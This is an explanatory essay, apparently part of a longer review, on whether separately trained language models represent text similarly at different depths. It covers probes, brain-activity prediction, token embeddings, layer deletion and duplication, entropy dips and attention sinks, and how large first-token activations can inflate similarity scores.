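### Do models agree where they are useful?

One way to find out is to compare only the part of each model that a task uses. Kim and Lee (2026) did this in *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace* for 50 models from six architecture families and three sets of exam questions: MMLU (general knowledge), MedQA (medicine) and AGIEval (admission and qualification tests). For each model and benchmark, they found the few directions that best separate correct from incorrect answers, called the readout subspace. They then compared these subspaces between models, using a score that doesn't depend on either model's axes.

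On the same benchmark, the score between unrelated models reached 0.87, compared with about 0.001 for random subspaces. Subspaces from different benchmarks were nearly at right angles, although those from benchmarks that demand similar skills overlapped somewhat. Kim and Lee conclude that the benchmark, rather than the model, determines this geometry.

But models that arrange their information very differently could produce the same pattern. In the earlier example of four remarks about football and tax, model A made topic its large coordinate and model B made mood its large coordinate, and their CKA was 0.02. If we keep only the direction that separates cheerful from gloomy remarks, the four remarks get the values +1, −1, +1 and −1 in A, and +10, −10, +10 and −10 in B. These differ only in scale, so a score based on the dot products between remarks would be 1. The values for topic, +1, +1,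 −1 and −1, would score 0 against either set of mood values. The two models would appear to agree perfectly within each task and not at all between tasks, because all accurate probes for a task have to reproduce the same labels.

Kim and Lee's result therefore shows that the same answers can be read from many models, which is evidence that the models' features are useful. It is weaker evidence that the models agree about anything the answer key leaves out. Kim and Lee also found that probes chose the right answer at least as often as the models did when answering normally, another sign that models don't always use the information that can be read from them.

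Transferring a probe from one model to another would be a stricter test. Usama and Chang tried this with their probes for whether a model would solve a problem. On other models, the probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. They beat that baseline in 78 of 91 pairs, so the probes did transfer, but only slightly. A low figure is hard to interpret because different models have unrelated axes, and the result depends on the method used to transfer the probe's weights.

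The middle layers of recent decoders resemble each other. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) compared six decoders, two of them from the Qwen3 family, at exactly half depth on 5,000 sentences from film reviews. On a measure related to CKA that corrects for chance, the median score was 0.907 and no pair scored below 0.83. Results from a single depth can't show whether similarity peaks there. The study also compared four models of the BERT type, which resembled one another fairly well (0.815) but resembled the decoders much less (0.390). Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers were the most useful in both BERT and decoders. If being useful for the same tasks were enough to make layers alike, we would expect the two groups to match better.

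The plateaus that Cheng and colleagues found extend into late layers that are mostly outside the region where different models agreed best. This also suggests that a layer can stay useful after its resemblance to other models has weakened.

### Predicting brain activity

Neuroscientists have used language models' layers for a task that lies between usefulness and agreement. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies that compared models with recordings from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. In 22 of them, people and models received the same material. The researchers then fitted a linear map $W$ from a layer's vectors to the recordings and tested it on new material:

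$$\text{brain score} = \text{corr}(X_{\text{new}}W,\; B_{\text{new}})$$

where $X_{\text{new}}$ holds the layer's vectors and $B_{\text{new}}$ the recorded activity. A high score means that the layer is useful for predicting the brain. It is also a loose form of agreement between two separate learners, although the map may stretch some directions and ignore others.

López-Cardona and colleagues treat convergence and the advantage of middle layers as separate hypotheses. If models and brains converge on the same representation of the world, then larger models, and models trained on more tasks or more kinds of input, should predict brain activity better. The middle-layer hypothesis is only about which layer of a given model does best, so either hypothesis could be true without the other.

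Support for the middle layers is broad but uneven. Antonello and colleagues found that LLaMA models predicted brain activity best at relatively early layers and then slowly got worse, while OPT models did best about three quarters of the way up. Cheng and colleagues had also found that OPT's high-dimensional phase comes later than other models'. Antonello and Cheng later reported that layers with higher intrinsic dimension predict brain activity better. These results suggest that prediction quality depends on a stage of processing that different models reach at different depths. But a layer whose vectors vary in more directions also gives a linear map more information to use in its predictions, so some of the relationship might have nothing to do with how brains represent language.

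In other models, the middle layers were not the best source of features. Brain scores rose steadily through the encoder of the speech model Whisper. The image-and-text model mPLUG-Owl did best in its late layers, and video models got worse from the early layers on.

The evidence for convergence is more contested. Antonello and colleagues found that brain scores rise with the logarithm of model size. Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and found that much of this gain came from larger models having vectors with more dimensions. Correcting for this could reverse the trend. This objection doesn't apply to a peak within one model, because vectors in an ordinary transformer have the same number of dimensions at every layer.

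López-Cardona and colleagues read each study and judged whether it supported a hypothesis, and they warn that the results about depth are qualitative because the studies differ in data and methods. One of the studies they reviewed, by Zada and colleagues, also compared separately trained models with each other. It used versions of BERT that had each learned a single language, and found that their representations were similar but rotated. The correlation between the models' representations increased through the late-middle layers and dropped at the last one, so these models agreed most at roughly the depth where many of the other studies found the best brain scores.

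## What ties the first and last layers to tokens?

In "The river froze overnight", the vector for "froze" identifies only that token when it enters the first layer. When it leaves the last layer, its dot product with the output vector for "overnight" has to be larger than its dot product with nearly any other token's output vector. Both ends of the model are therefore tied to its vocabulary, which should make the outer layers differ between models with different vocabularies but could make them alike in models that share one.

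### Putting words back together

Tokenizers usually give common words their own token and split rarer ones. In this invented example, two tokenizers split three verbs as follows.

| | Tokenizer 1 | Tokenizer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| circumnavigate | circum + navig + ate | circumn + av + igate |
| investigate | invest + ig + ate | invest + igate |
| hesitate | hesit + ate | hesitate |

At the embedding layer, a model with tokenizer 1 has the same last-token vector for all three verbs. A model with tokenizer 2 has one vector for "circumnavigate" and "investigate" and another for "hesitate". The two models arrange the verbs differently only because their tokenizers split them in different places. Neither arrangement puts "circumnavigate" close to "sail round".

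To represent the verb, a model has to combine its pieces. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the whole word can be available only at its last piece, which is "ate" in one model and "igate" in the other. Once attention has added information from the earlier pieces, both models can represent the verb similarly to "sail round", and the different splits matter less.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found attention heads that help combine a word's tokens. They compared 16-token sequences whose last four tokens formed one word, such as "circumnavigate" or "shenanigans", with sequences that didn't end in such a word. In Pythia-2.8B, one head in layer 2 moved information from the word's earlier tokens to its last token, which attended most strongly to the word's first token. This pattern was absent in the other sequences. In the GPT-2, Phi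 and Pythia models, early layers also directed much of their attention to nearby tokens, and attention became less local with depth.

### Choosing the next token

Let $x$ be the last layer's vector after the final normalisation, and $u_t$ the unembedding matrix's column for token $t$. The softmax then gives, for any two tokens $a$ and $b$,

$$\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = x \cdot (u_a - u_b)$$

The vector affects the prediction only through these products. In the middle layers, the vector for "froze" has a second use, because attention in the layers above can pass information from it to later tokens. After the last layer, the vector is only multiplied by the unembedding matrix, so information that would help predict later words but not the next one has no use there.

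The tokenizer also affects the last layers. If a text about Magellan continues with "circumnavigate", the model with tokenizer 1 has to predict "circum", which could also begin "circumvent". The other model has to predict "circumn", which commits it to "circumnavigate". Two models that predict the same word may therefore need final vectors that distinguish between different sets of words.

### Deleting and swapping layers

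Lad and colleagues tested how much individual layers matter in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They either deleted a layer, so that the residual stream passed through unchanged, or swapped two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy, which measures how often the token a model ranks most likely is correct.

That range can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model, leaving probability spread over many tokens. Swapping the last layer with the one before it did similar damage in some models, but GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Deleting or swapping middle layers did comparatively little harm, and swapping did less than deleting. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) also removed and reordered layers in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, and found that the lower and final layers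 differ from the middle ones.

Attention in the first layer can already use earlier tokens, so Lad and colleagues aren't quite right to explain that layer's importance by calling it an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token. Their description does fit the first feed-forward part in Pythia, which runs the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer in parallel, but in GPT-2 that part's input also includes the output of the first layer's attention.

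Some of the damage may also come from deleting a layer's whole output. Suppose a layer adds (0, 5) to every vector, whatever the text. Later layers were trained with that 5 present and may fail without it, even though it carries no information. Replacing the layer's output with its average would keep the constant. Lad and colleagues deleted the whole output instead so that the results would be comparable with the swaps.

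### What a harmless deletion shows

Deleting a layer may do little harm because it contributes little, because other layers do similar work, or because later layers compensate. Suppose twenty layers each add 0.05 to a coordinate that ends at 1. Deleting any one leaves 0.95, which may hardly change the prediction, but deleting all twenty removes the information. The middle layers can therefore be essential as a group even if no single one is.

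In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ask whether deeper models compose features into computations that shallow models can't perform, or spread the same kinds of computation over more layers. The fact that some layers can be deleted without harm suggests the second for much ordinary text, since a strict chain of steps would break if one were missing. But an average over ordinary text could hide less common cases that do need such a chain.

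If a layer still works when a swap gives it the vector that its neighbour normally receives, the two layers must read the stream in roughly the same coordinates. Lad and colleagues also used CKA to compare layers of the same model and found blocks of neighbouring layers with similar representations.

None of this shows that the middle layers of two models have the same content. Suppose the two models that arranged remarks about football and tax differently each had an extra layer that did almost nothing. Deleting that layer would harm neither model, but the CKA between the models would still be 0.02. Conversely, the first layer might do the same job in every model that fails without it.

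### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined these results with measurements on 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families and proposed that inference has four stages. In the first, which they call detokenization, the model assembles words and names from their tokens.

The second stage, feature engineering, builds features that represent meaning. Lad and colleagues looked for these by training probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. The probes did best in the middle layers, but the peak was small, with accuracies between roughly 50% and 65% where guessing gives 50%. In these layers, the logit lens's predictions of the next token were still very uncertain.

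That uncertainty begins to fall around the midpoint. Lad and colleagues call this third stage prediction ensembling because many neurons seem to contribute to the same prediction. To find "prediction neurons", they multiplied each feed-forward neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix and looked for neurons that strongly raise the scores of a few tokens. These were most common about 85% of the way through the model. In GPT-2 XL, probes on groups of these neurons predicted whether the next token ended in "-ing" better than any single neuron did, and sometimes better than the model itself.

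In the last stage, residual sharpening, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens come to outnumber prediction neurons, and the feed-forward parts add larger vectors. When Lad and colleagues repeated once blocks of five layers from the second half of a model, the final predictions became more certain.

These stages suggest that about half of the model's layers help prepare for the next token, not just the last one or two. The boundaries are approximate because several stages may overlap in one layer, and individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. Lad and colleagues describe the stages as both a hypothesis and a framework in the preprint, but the abstract of the published version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), offers only a hypothesis for interpreting computation at different depths.

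### Models can have similar token embeddings

If being tied to tokens made models different, their embedding tables should have little in common. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* by comparing models that share a tokenizer within each of three families (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2). They computed the cosine between every pair of vectors for the same 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated one model's cosines with another's. This is a form of RSA with tokens in place of sentences.

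Most models in the same family had highly correlated cosines, although their vectors differ in length. The correlations between Llama 3 models and their instruction-tuned versions were near 1. The token vectors also reflect meaning. In GPT-2-medium, for example, the nearest neighbours of "Nissan" include "Mazda", "Hyundai" and "Toyota".

Correlations were low for two exceptions, the Gemma 2 models and the input embedding tables of the larger Llama 3 models. Many models are "tied", meaning they use one table for both input and output, but these Llama models have separate tables, and their unembedding vectors did match.

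Lee and colleagues also compared each token's immediate surroundings. They approximated its vector $e_i$ as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours,

$$e_i \approx \sum_j w_{ij}\, e_j, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

and compared the weights across models. Rotating, rescaling or shifting the whole table leaves the weights unchanged. Most tokens had very similar weights in different models, and the trend also held for Gemma 2 and the Llama 3 input embeddings. Some tokens had no similarity at all, perhaps because they hardly occurred in the training data and kept their random starting vectors.

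The input tables of the exceptional models may therefore have similar local groupings of tokens but different overall arrangements. Lee and colleagues also compared a second local measure, each token's intrinsic dimension, which they estimated as the number of directions needed to explain 95% of the variance among its 1,200 nearest neighbours. These estimates correlated well between models in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families but poorly within Gemma 2.

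Several of the SAE comparisons used Gemma 2 models, so their low scores in early layers may partly reflect something unusual about the Gemma family. This can't be the whole explanation, because comparisons involving layer 0 were also not significant in Pythia.

Similar token vectors may even help to match the layers in between. Lee and colleagues used 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map from one model's unembedding vectors to another's. Although they fitted the map only to the output vocabulary, it also worked for steering vectors, which act on hidden layers. Once mapped, steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters could steer the 8-billion-parameter model.

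All of these comparisons are between models in the same family, which Lee and colleagues assume learned from much of the same text. The results can't show how similar the embeddings of a Llama and a Qwen model would be. Zhou and colleagues compared Goldfish and Pythia models and found the highest agreement at the first and last layers, which suggests that such similarity can extend beyond one family.

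### Why equal predictions imply similar final vectors

Theory also gives a reason to expect agreement at the last layer. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove that, under certain conditions, two models that always make the same predictions have final vectors related by an invertible linear map.

The proof starts from the equation for log probabilities above. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the two models' final vectors for the same text, and $u$ and $u'$ their output vectors. If both models give every token the same probability, then for any tokens $a$ and $b$

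$$x \cdot (u_a - u_b) = x' \cdot (u'_a - u'_b)$$

Suppose the final vectors have $M$ coordinates. We choose $M$ pairs of tokens and make their differences the columns of two square matrices, $D$ for the first model and $D'$ for the second. The $M$ equations become $xD = x'D'$, and if both matrices are invertible,

$$x' = x\,D D'^{-1}$$

The matrix $DD'^{-1}$ depends on the tokens we chose but not on the text, so the same map works for every input. A similar argument shows that the output vectors are also equal up to a linear map.

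| Condition | Does it hold for real language models? |
|---|---|
| Both models apply a softmax to dot products with output vectors | Yes for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which Roeder and colleagues include |
| Both models choose among the same tokens | Only if they share a vocabulary |
| Both models' final vectors have the same length | Often not, if the models differ in size |
| In both models, $M$ differences between output vectors are linearly independent (the "diversity condition") | Usually, because the vocabulary is much larger than $M$ |
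| Both models give exactly the same probabilities for every input | Not for separately trained models |

The diversity condition requires at least $M + 1$ tokens. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 coordinates, so it would need 2,305 tokens, far fewer than a modern vocabulary contains.

The last condition is the most restrictive, because models with nearly equal predictions may have quite different final vectors. Suppose a model's output vectors differ by at most 0.01 along some direction. Moving the final vector by 10 in that direction changes the log ratio of any two tokens' probabilities by at most 0.1, so the predictions barely constrain this part of the vector.

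Common measures of predictive similarity also give little weight to rare tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in 10,000, the log probabilities differ by 4.6. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions, might be only about 0.0001. Roeder and colleagues report that final representations come closer to being linear transformations of each other with more data, larger networks and further training, so the result isn't limited to the ideal case.

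Two models can have a low similarity score even when a linear map turns one model's representations exactly into the other's. In the example of football and tax, model A represents topic as ±10 and mood as ±1, while model B uses ±1 and ±10. Multiplying the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 10 turns A into B. If a token's output vector is (0.1, 1) in A and (1, 0.1) in B, the token gets the same score in both models for every remark. For example, the cheerful football remark gives 10 × 0.1 + 1 × 1 = 2 in A and 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2 in B. If every token's output vectors matched in this way, the models would make identical predictions, although their CKA is 0.02.

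Roeder and colleagues' result therefore predicts a good match on measures that allow any linear map, such as linear predictivity, but it doesn't predict a high CKA, RSA or Procrustes score. It also doesn't directly constrain the middle layers, because two models can compute the same final vectors in different ways.

The theorem fits one of Lee and colleagues' exceptions. In Llama 3 models with separate input and output tables, the predictions constrain the output table much more directly than the input table, because later layers can rearrange whatever the input table provides. These models matched on output vectors but not on input vectors. Tied models use one table for both, so the constraint on the output vectors also applies to the input vectors. The theorem can't fully explain these results, because the models differ in width and a match up to a linear map doesn't guarantee similar cosines.

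Roeder and colleagues' result also leaves open whether the shared representation describes the world. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) notes that the result relates two learned representations to each other, whereas identifiability theory usually aims to recover the true variables that generated the data. Two models could therefore match perfectly and both be wrong about those variables.

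### Depth phases in newer models

Two analyses from 2026 suggest where the influence of the input tokens ends and that of the output tokens takes over. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checks key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers introduce the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens. It first estimates how a small change at layer $l$ would affect the final vectors, on average over a thousand prompts:

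$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial x_{l,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{scores} = \text{norm}(x_l J_l)\,W_U$$

Here $t$ is the token whose vector changes, and $t'$ is that token or any later one. Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. At each layer, the method produces one direction for each vocabulary token. A vector that points in that direction tends to make the model produce that token now or later.

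The researchers used CKA to compare these sets of directions between layers of the same model. They found three blocks, which they called "sensory", "workspace" and "motor". On a scale from 0 at the first layer to 100 at the last, the workspace runs from about 38 to about 92. They also measured how often the lens's top word stayed the same from one position in the text to nearby ones, which bears on how closely a layer is tied to individual tokens. The rate was close to chance in the early layers, rose sharply near layer 38, peaked in the middle block and fell back towards chance at the end. So the lens tends to show a topic that persists across several tokens in the middle block, and the next token in the last layers.

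The lens may simply fail in the early layers, so Anthropic's researchers also tested the first boundary without it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings,

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

and varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. In the early layers, the vector moved gradually from one country's to the other's. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This suggests that something changes at that depth whether or not the lens can read the layers before it, although the test used only country names.

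In the middle layers, the few lens directions active at any point account for at most 10% of the variance, so the boundaries may not apply to the rest of the vector. The transitions were more gradual in some models, and the researchers note that sampling only 25 layers makes transitions look sharper than they are. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the lens finds something significant but cautions against reading too much into such post-hoc analysis.

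On 8 July 2026, Elie Bakouch of the company Prime Intellect released the other analysis, which compared 38 open models, including Llama, Qwen and OLMo. According to *GGUF Quantizer Independently Fingerprints the Universal Depth Layout*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, he used CKA and the Jacobian lens and found boundaries at 46.5% and 64.1% of depth, regardless of model size.

| Analysis | Mostly input | Middle | Mostly output |
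|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues, 16 models | early layers | up to about 50% | from about 50% |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | up to about 38% | about 38% to 92% | from about 92% |
| Bakouch, 38 models, as the forum post reports | up to 46.5% | 46.5% to 64.1% | from 64.1% |

All three analyses place a middle phase between two that are more closely tied to tokens, but they disagree about its extent. Anthropic's workspace covers more than half of the model, while Bakouch's middle phase covers less than a fifth. A layer at 80% of depth is part of Anthropic's workspace but falls in Bakouch's output preparation phase. The forum post equates Bakouch's middle phase with Lad and colleagues' two middle stages combined, but Lad and colleagues' prediction neurons are most common at 85% of depth, well outside Bakouch's middle phase. The analyses use different models and may draw boundaries by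 different rules, so the exact percentages aren't yet a reliable guide to where models should agree.

Noise in estimating the lens probably doesn't explain the disagreement. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* provides a lens for every layer of one open model. Two versions fitted to separate halves of the prompts were almost identical, with a median CKA of 0.997 between matching layers.

The forum post presents further evidence from llama.cpp, a program that compresses models by storing some weights with four bits and others with six. In three compressed models, the share of six-bit layers was lower in Bakouch's middle phase than in the first phase, which the post treats as independent confirmation that the middle layers tolerate more error. But the reported counts for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B exactly match a fixed rule that gives six bits to roughly the first and last eighths of the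 layers and to every third layer in between, regardless of the weights. The post acknowledges that some of the pattern comes from fixed rules. The middle phase also contains only five or six layers in each model, so changing one layer shifts the six-bit share by 17 to 20 percentage points.

Anthropic's CKA scores compare layers within one model, so even if every model had the same boundaries, their middle layers could still represent different things. The Jacobian lens labels each direction with a token, so researchers could match directions between two models with the same tokenizer and score how similarly they are arranged at every depth. At the last layer, these directions are essentially the unembedding vectors, which Lee and colleagues have already compared. Repeating their comparison at the other layers would show whether two models agree more in the workspace than at the output.

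## Why would agreement peak in the middle?

If separately trained models do agree most at middle depth, there are at least four possible causes. The first and last layers have to handle particular tokens, which may make models differ more there than in the middle layers, where this constraint may be weaker. Training on next-token prediction may compress the vectors at middle depth, leaving fewer ways for them to differ between models. Models may be alike because their developers use similar text and designs. Or the world may have a structure that any good learner comes to represent.

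All four could be true at once, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | Where agreement should be highest | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens constrain the ends | the middle, most clearly if the vocabularies differ | the tokenizer |
| Next-token training compresses the middle | where compression is strongest | the training objective |
| Models have similar data and designs | no particular depth | the training text or the architecture |
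| The world has a structure that good learners find | wherever models represent the world | the world that the text describes |

Similar training and a structured world could explain why models agree, but not why they agree more at layer 16 than at layer 30. The explanation from tokens gives a reason for models to differ in their first and last layers, but no reason for them to agree in the middle. A full explanation therefore probably needs one cause for the agreement and another for why it peaks in the middle.

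### Running the middle layers twice

Lad and colleagues' experiments with deleting and swapping layers suggest that neighbouring middle layers can process each other's input. David Noel Ng, who blogs as dnhkng, went further in an informal experiment. Without changing any weights, he duplicated a block of seven middle layers in a version of Qwen2-72B, so that every text passed through the block twice. The resulting model ranked first on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models.

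In a forum post, *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (2026), he wrote that performance improved on all the leaderboard's benchmarks, but the model's description, which AlphaNeural's *RYS XLarge* reproduces, lists a 2.05% fall on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The other five scores rose, by 17.72% on a test of multi-step reasoning, 8.16% on hard mathematics and less than 3% on the rest.

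In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng (2026) tried the same thing on Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. He repeated every block of neighbouring layers and scored each version on 16 maths questions and 16 questions about emotions in social situations. The blocks that helped were in the middle. He then retested 397 of the most promising versions, including some with more complicated repetitions, on 120 maths questions and 139 social situations. Repeating layers 26 to 33 raised the maths score by 0.028 and the emotion score by 0.101, on scales from 0 to 1. Repeating layer 33 alone raised them by 0.018 and 0.095.

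The maths gains are worth two or three questions out of 120, and picking the best of 397 versions on the same questions could produce that much by luck. The emotion gains are larger, but they depend on which questions are used. On the original 16 situations, repeating a single layer, including layer 33, never raised the score by more than 0.013. The success of repeating layer 33 alone on the larger set is also hard to reconcile with Ng's view that the middle layers form circuits that only work as a whole.

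If a block can take its own output as input, the vectors that enter and leave it must have roughly the same format, as one would expect of layers that are less tied to tokens. Ng describes a universal language, partly because an English and a Chinese sentence with the same content had more similar vectors than two English sentences with different content. But he compared only four sentences, and the language he describes is internal to one model.

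### A measure of compression

The evidence for compression comes mainly from the entropy measure of Skean and colleagues. Put the vectors of $N$ tokens into the rows of a matrix $Z$, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $K = ZZ^{\top}$, the table of dot products between tokens. Their matrix-based entropy is

$$S_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i \left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\text{tr}(K)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

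The trace, $\text{tr}(K)$, is the sum of the tokens' squared lengths. Each fraction is therefore the share of the total squared length that lies along one of the main directions in the cloud of vectors. Calling that share $p_i$ and letting $\alpha$ approach 1, which is the case Skean and colleagues mostly use, gives the familiar formula

$$S_1(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

If four tokens have equal length and are all at right angles to each other, each has a share of one quarter, and the entropy is 2 bits. If all four point the same way, the entropy is 0. But if the four tokens are at right angles and one is ten times as long as the others, its share is 100/103 and the entropy is only 0.24 bits, even though the tokens still point in four different directions.

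The dip at middle depth is in prompt entropy, which applies this formula to all the tokens in one prompt. Dataset entropy applies it to whole texts. On Wikipedia text, the dip was pronounced in the decoder Pythia-410M. Among Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, it was deeper in the larger ones. It also deepened during training, when the middle layers changed most and the earliest layers hardly changed after the initial phase.

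BERT's entropy stayed high throughout. Skean and colleagues suggest that a model that sees the whole sentence at once has less need to discard detail, whereas a model that predicts the next token filters it out. Image models supported this explanation. ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE, which don't predict the next patch of an image, had no mid-depth bottleneck, while AIM, which does, had the same dip as Pythia. They conclude that the bottleneck comes from autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict each item from the ones before it.

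One image model is weak evidence for that conclusion, and Mamba counts against it. Mamba is also trained to predict the next token, but its curve was much flatter than Pythia's. The main difference between the two is that Mamba has no attention, so the dip may depend on both next-token training and attention.

A transformer decoder can apparently work without near-zero entropy in its middle layers. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) describes language models with fewer dimensions in those layers. In the ordinary model used for comparison, normalised entropy fell nearly to zero in the middle. In the narrower model, it fell in the early layers but stayed higher from the bottleneck to the output.

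The kind of text also matters. When Skean and colleagues repeated tokens within a prompt, entropy in Pythia's middle layers fell sharply. But in an earlier paper, they found that with 512 random tokens, training increased compression mainly near the final layers.

### One token longer than all the rest

Skean and colleagues also measured the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts and found them only mildly compressed. The large drop appeared after the model added these outputs to the residual stream, so something already in the stream had to be responsible.

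*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) traces the drop to the first token. In many decoders, a few coordinates of this token's vector grow to thousands of times the usual size, which researchers call massive activations. The same token acts as an "attention sink", attracting much of the attention in the middle layers. A head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so a head with no useful information to move still has to attend to something. The first token is convenient because the vector that the head copies from it is close to zero.

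The link to entropy follows from the geometry. Let $M$ be the first token's squared length and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and let $\alpha$ now stand for the share of $R$ that lies along the first token's direction. The total squared length in that direction is $M + \alpha R$. The main direction of the whole cloud captures at least as much as any other direction, so its share is

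$$p_1 \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

Suppose the first token has length 1,000, and 100 other tokens have length 10 and are spread evenly over ten directions at right angles to it. Then $M$ is 1,000,000, $R$ is 10,000 and $p_1$ is 0.99. The entropy is 0.11 bits, compared with 3.32 bits without the first token.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured entropy and the first token's length in six models on 7,500 school mathematics problems. Entropy fell at the layers where the first token's length rose sharply, and the layer-to-layer changes in the two had an average correlation of −0.9. In Pythia-410M, the length jumped at layer 5 regardless of the prompt. In the Pythia models they followed through training, the pattern had appeared by about step 1,000 of 143,000. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, an upper limit on entropy derived from the formula above almost exactly matched the measured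 value.

They also set the first feed-forward part's contribution to the first token to zero in Llama-3-8B. Entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B build up their large activations in more than one stage, and the dip vanished only when they removed every stage. In some models, however, the attention sinks persisted without the dip.

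This makes it doubtful that the dip shows models reducing a text to its meaning, because one token, often a marker with no content, accounts for nearly all of the dip. The intervention also changes what attention does in every later layer, so it would be useful to add a simpler check by running the model normally and computing the entropy without the first token. If the dip largely disappears, little compression is left to explain why models agree.

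Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that the large activations stop tokens from mixing further between about 20% and 85% of depth, and that this is why middle layers do well on tasks such as sorting texts by topic. Their linear classifiers did best between 25% and 75% of depth, inside the compressed phase. But that phase covers about two thirds of the model, so a broad peak could easily fall inside it by coincidence.

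Two other results place the best layers near the edge of the compressed region. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), clean separation by meaning appeared only in later layers, after entropy had begun to rise. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) found the same large activations and compression in Evo, a model of DNA sequences. Compression began at layer 11, and the paper recommends taking features from layer 10.

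Evo has the dip even though it was trained on DNA, so the dip alone isn't evidence that models have found the same concepts in human text.

### How entropy can be low where dimension is high

Cheng and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension peaks at roughly the depth where Skean and colleagues found the lowest entropy. These findings could not both be right if intrinsic dimension and entropy both measured how many directions a layer uses.

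Prompt entropy compares the tokens within one text, while Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of many texts. A layer could in principle give the tokens within each text similar vectors while keeping the vectors of different texts far apart.

But this can't be the main reason. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) estimated the dimension from all the tokens within one prompt, as Skean and colleagues did for entropy. It used 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens and four of Cheng and colleagues' five models. Dimension still peaked in the early to middle layers.

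The remaining difference is in how the two formulas weight tokens. Entropy weights each token by its squared length, so one very long vector can dominate it. Intrinsic dimension depends on the ratios between a token's distances to its neighbours, and each token counts once. In the example with 101 tokens, the first token supplies 99% of the squared length but less than 1% of the ratios. The other hundred tokens can fill their ten directions as evenly as before. Both measures would be correct, even though the entropy would be close to zero and the estimated dimension close to ten.

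Some conflict would still remain without the large token, because entropy describes the whole cloud of vectors while intrinsic dimension describes small neighbourhoods within it. A long, thin cigar has most of its spread along one line, but each point inside it has close neighbours in all three directions. Similarly, a layer can stretch its vectors along one direction, which lowers entropy, while their intrinsic dimension rises.

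The choice of tokens does explain another disagreement, over whether shuffling the words raises or lowers the dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues compared tokens within one text and found that shuffling raised it. The tokens of an intact text share a subject, which limits how they vary, and shuffling removes that limit. Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of different texts and found that shuffling lowered the dimension. When the texts are intact, their last tokens can differ in everything that came before them. After shuffling, the last token has less coherent context to carry, so it probably reflects little more than a few words.

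In the middle layers, the vectors vary locally in more ways than at most other depths, so the evidence does not support the idea that models agree there because they have only a few directions left. Cheng and colleagues also found the best matches between models in the high-dimensional layers, the opposite of what a simple compression account predicts.

### How large activations can produce a false peak

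Large activations can raise a similarity score even when the models have nothing else in common. The two models that arranged four remarks about football and tax differently had a CKA of 0.02. Suppose each model also has a fifth vector, for the token that opens the text, which points in a direction of its own and has a length of 100, about ten times the length of the others. The CKA rises to 0.998, although the four remarks are still arranged as differently as before. If the fifth vector has a length of 1,000, the CKA is above 0.999999.

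A study that used every token as a separate row would have this problem. Most studies use one vector per text, which helps, but the problem can return if that vector is an average over tokens. If the first token's vector has a length of 1,000, it adds a vector of length 100 to the average for a 10-token text and one of length 50 to the average for a 20-token text. If ordinary tokens' vectors have a length of about 10, the averages vary mainly with the number of tokens. Two models would then appear to represent the content of the texts similarly, when the similarity mainly reflects how many tokens each text has.

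Including the first token when averaging over texts of different lengths can produce a peak in the middle layers, because that token's vector is longest there and other tokens' vectors catch up near the output. Researchers can prevent this by leaving the first token out of the average or by using texts of equal length. It evidently doesn't always happen, since most of Wu and Khosla's averaged vectors gave no middle peak.

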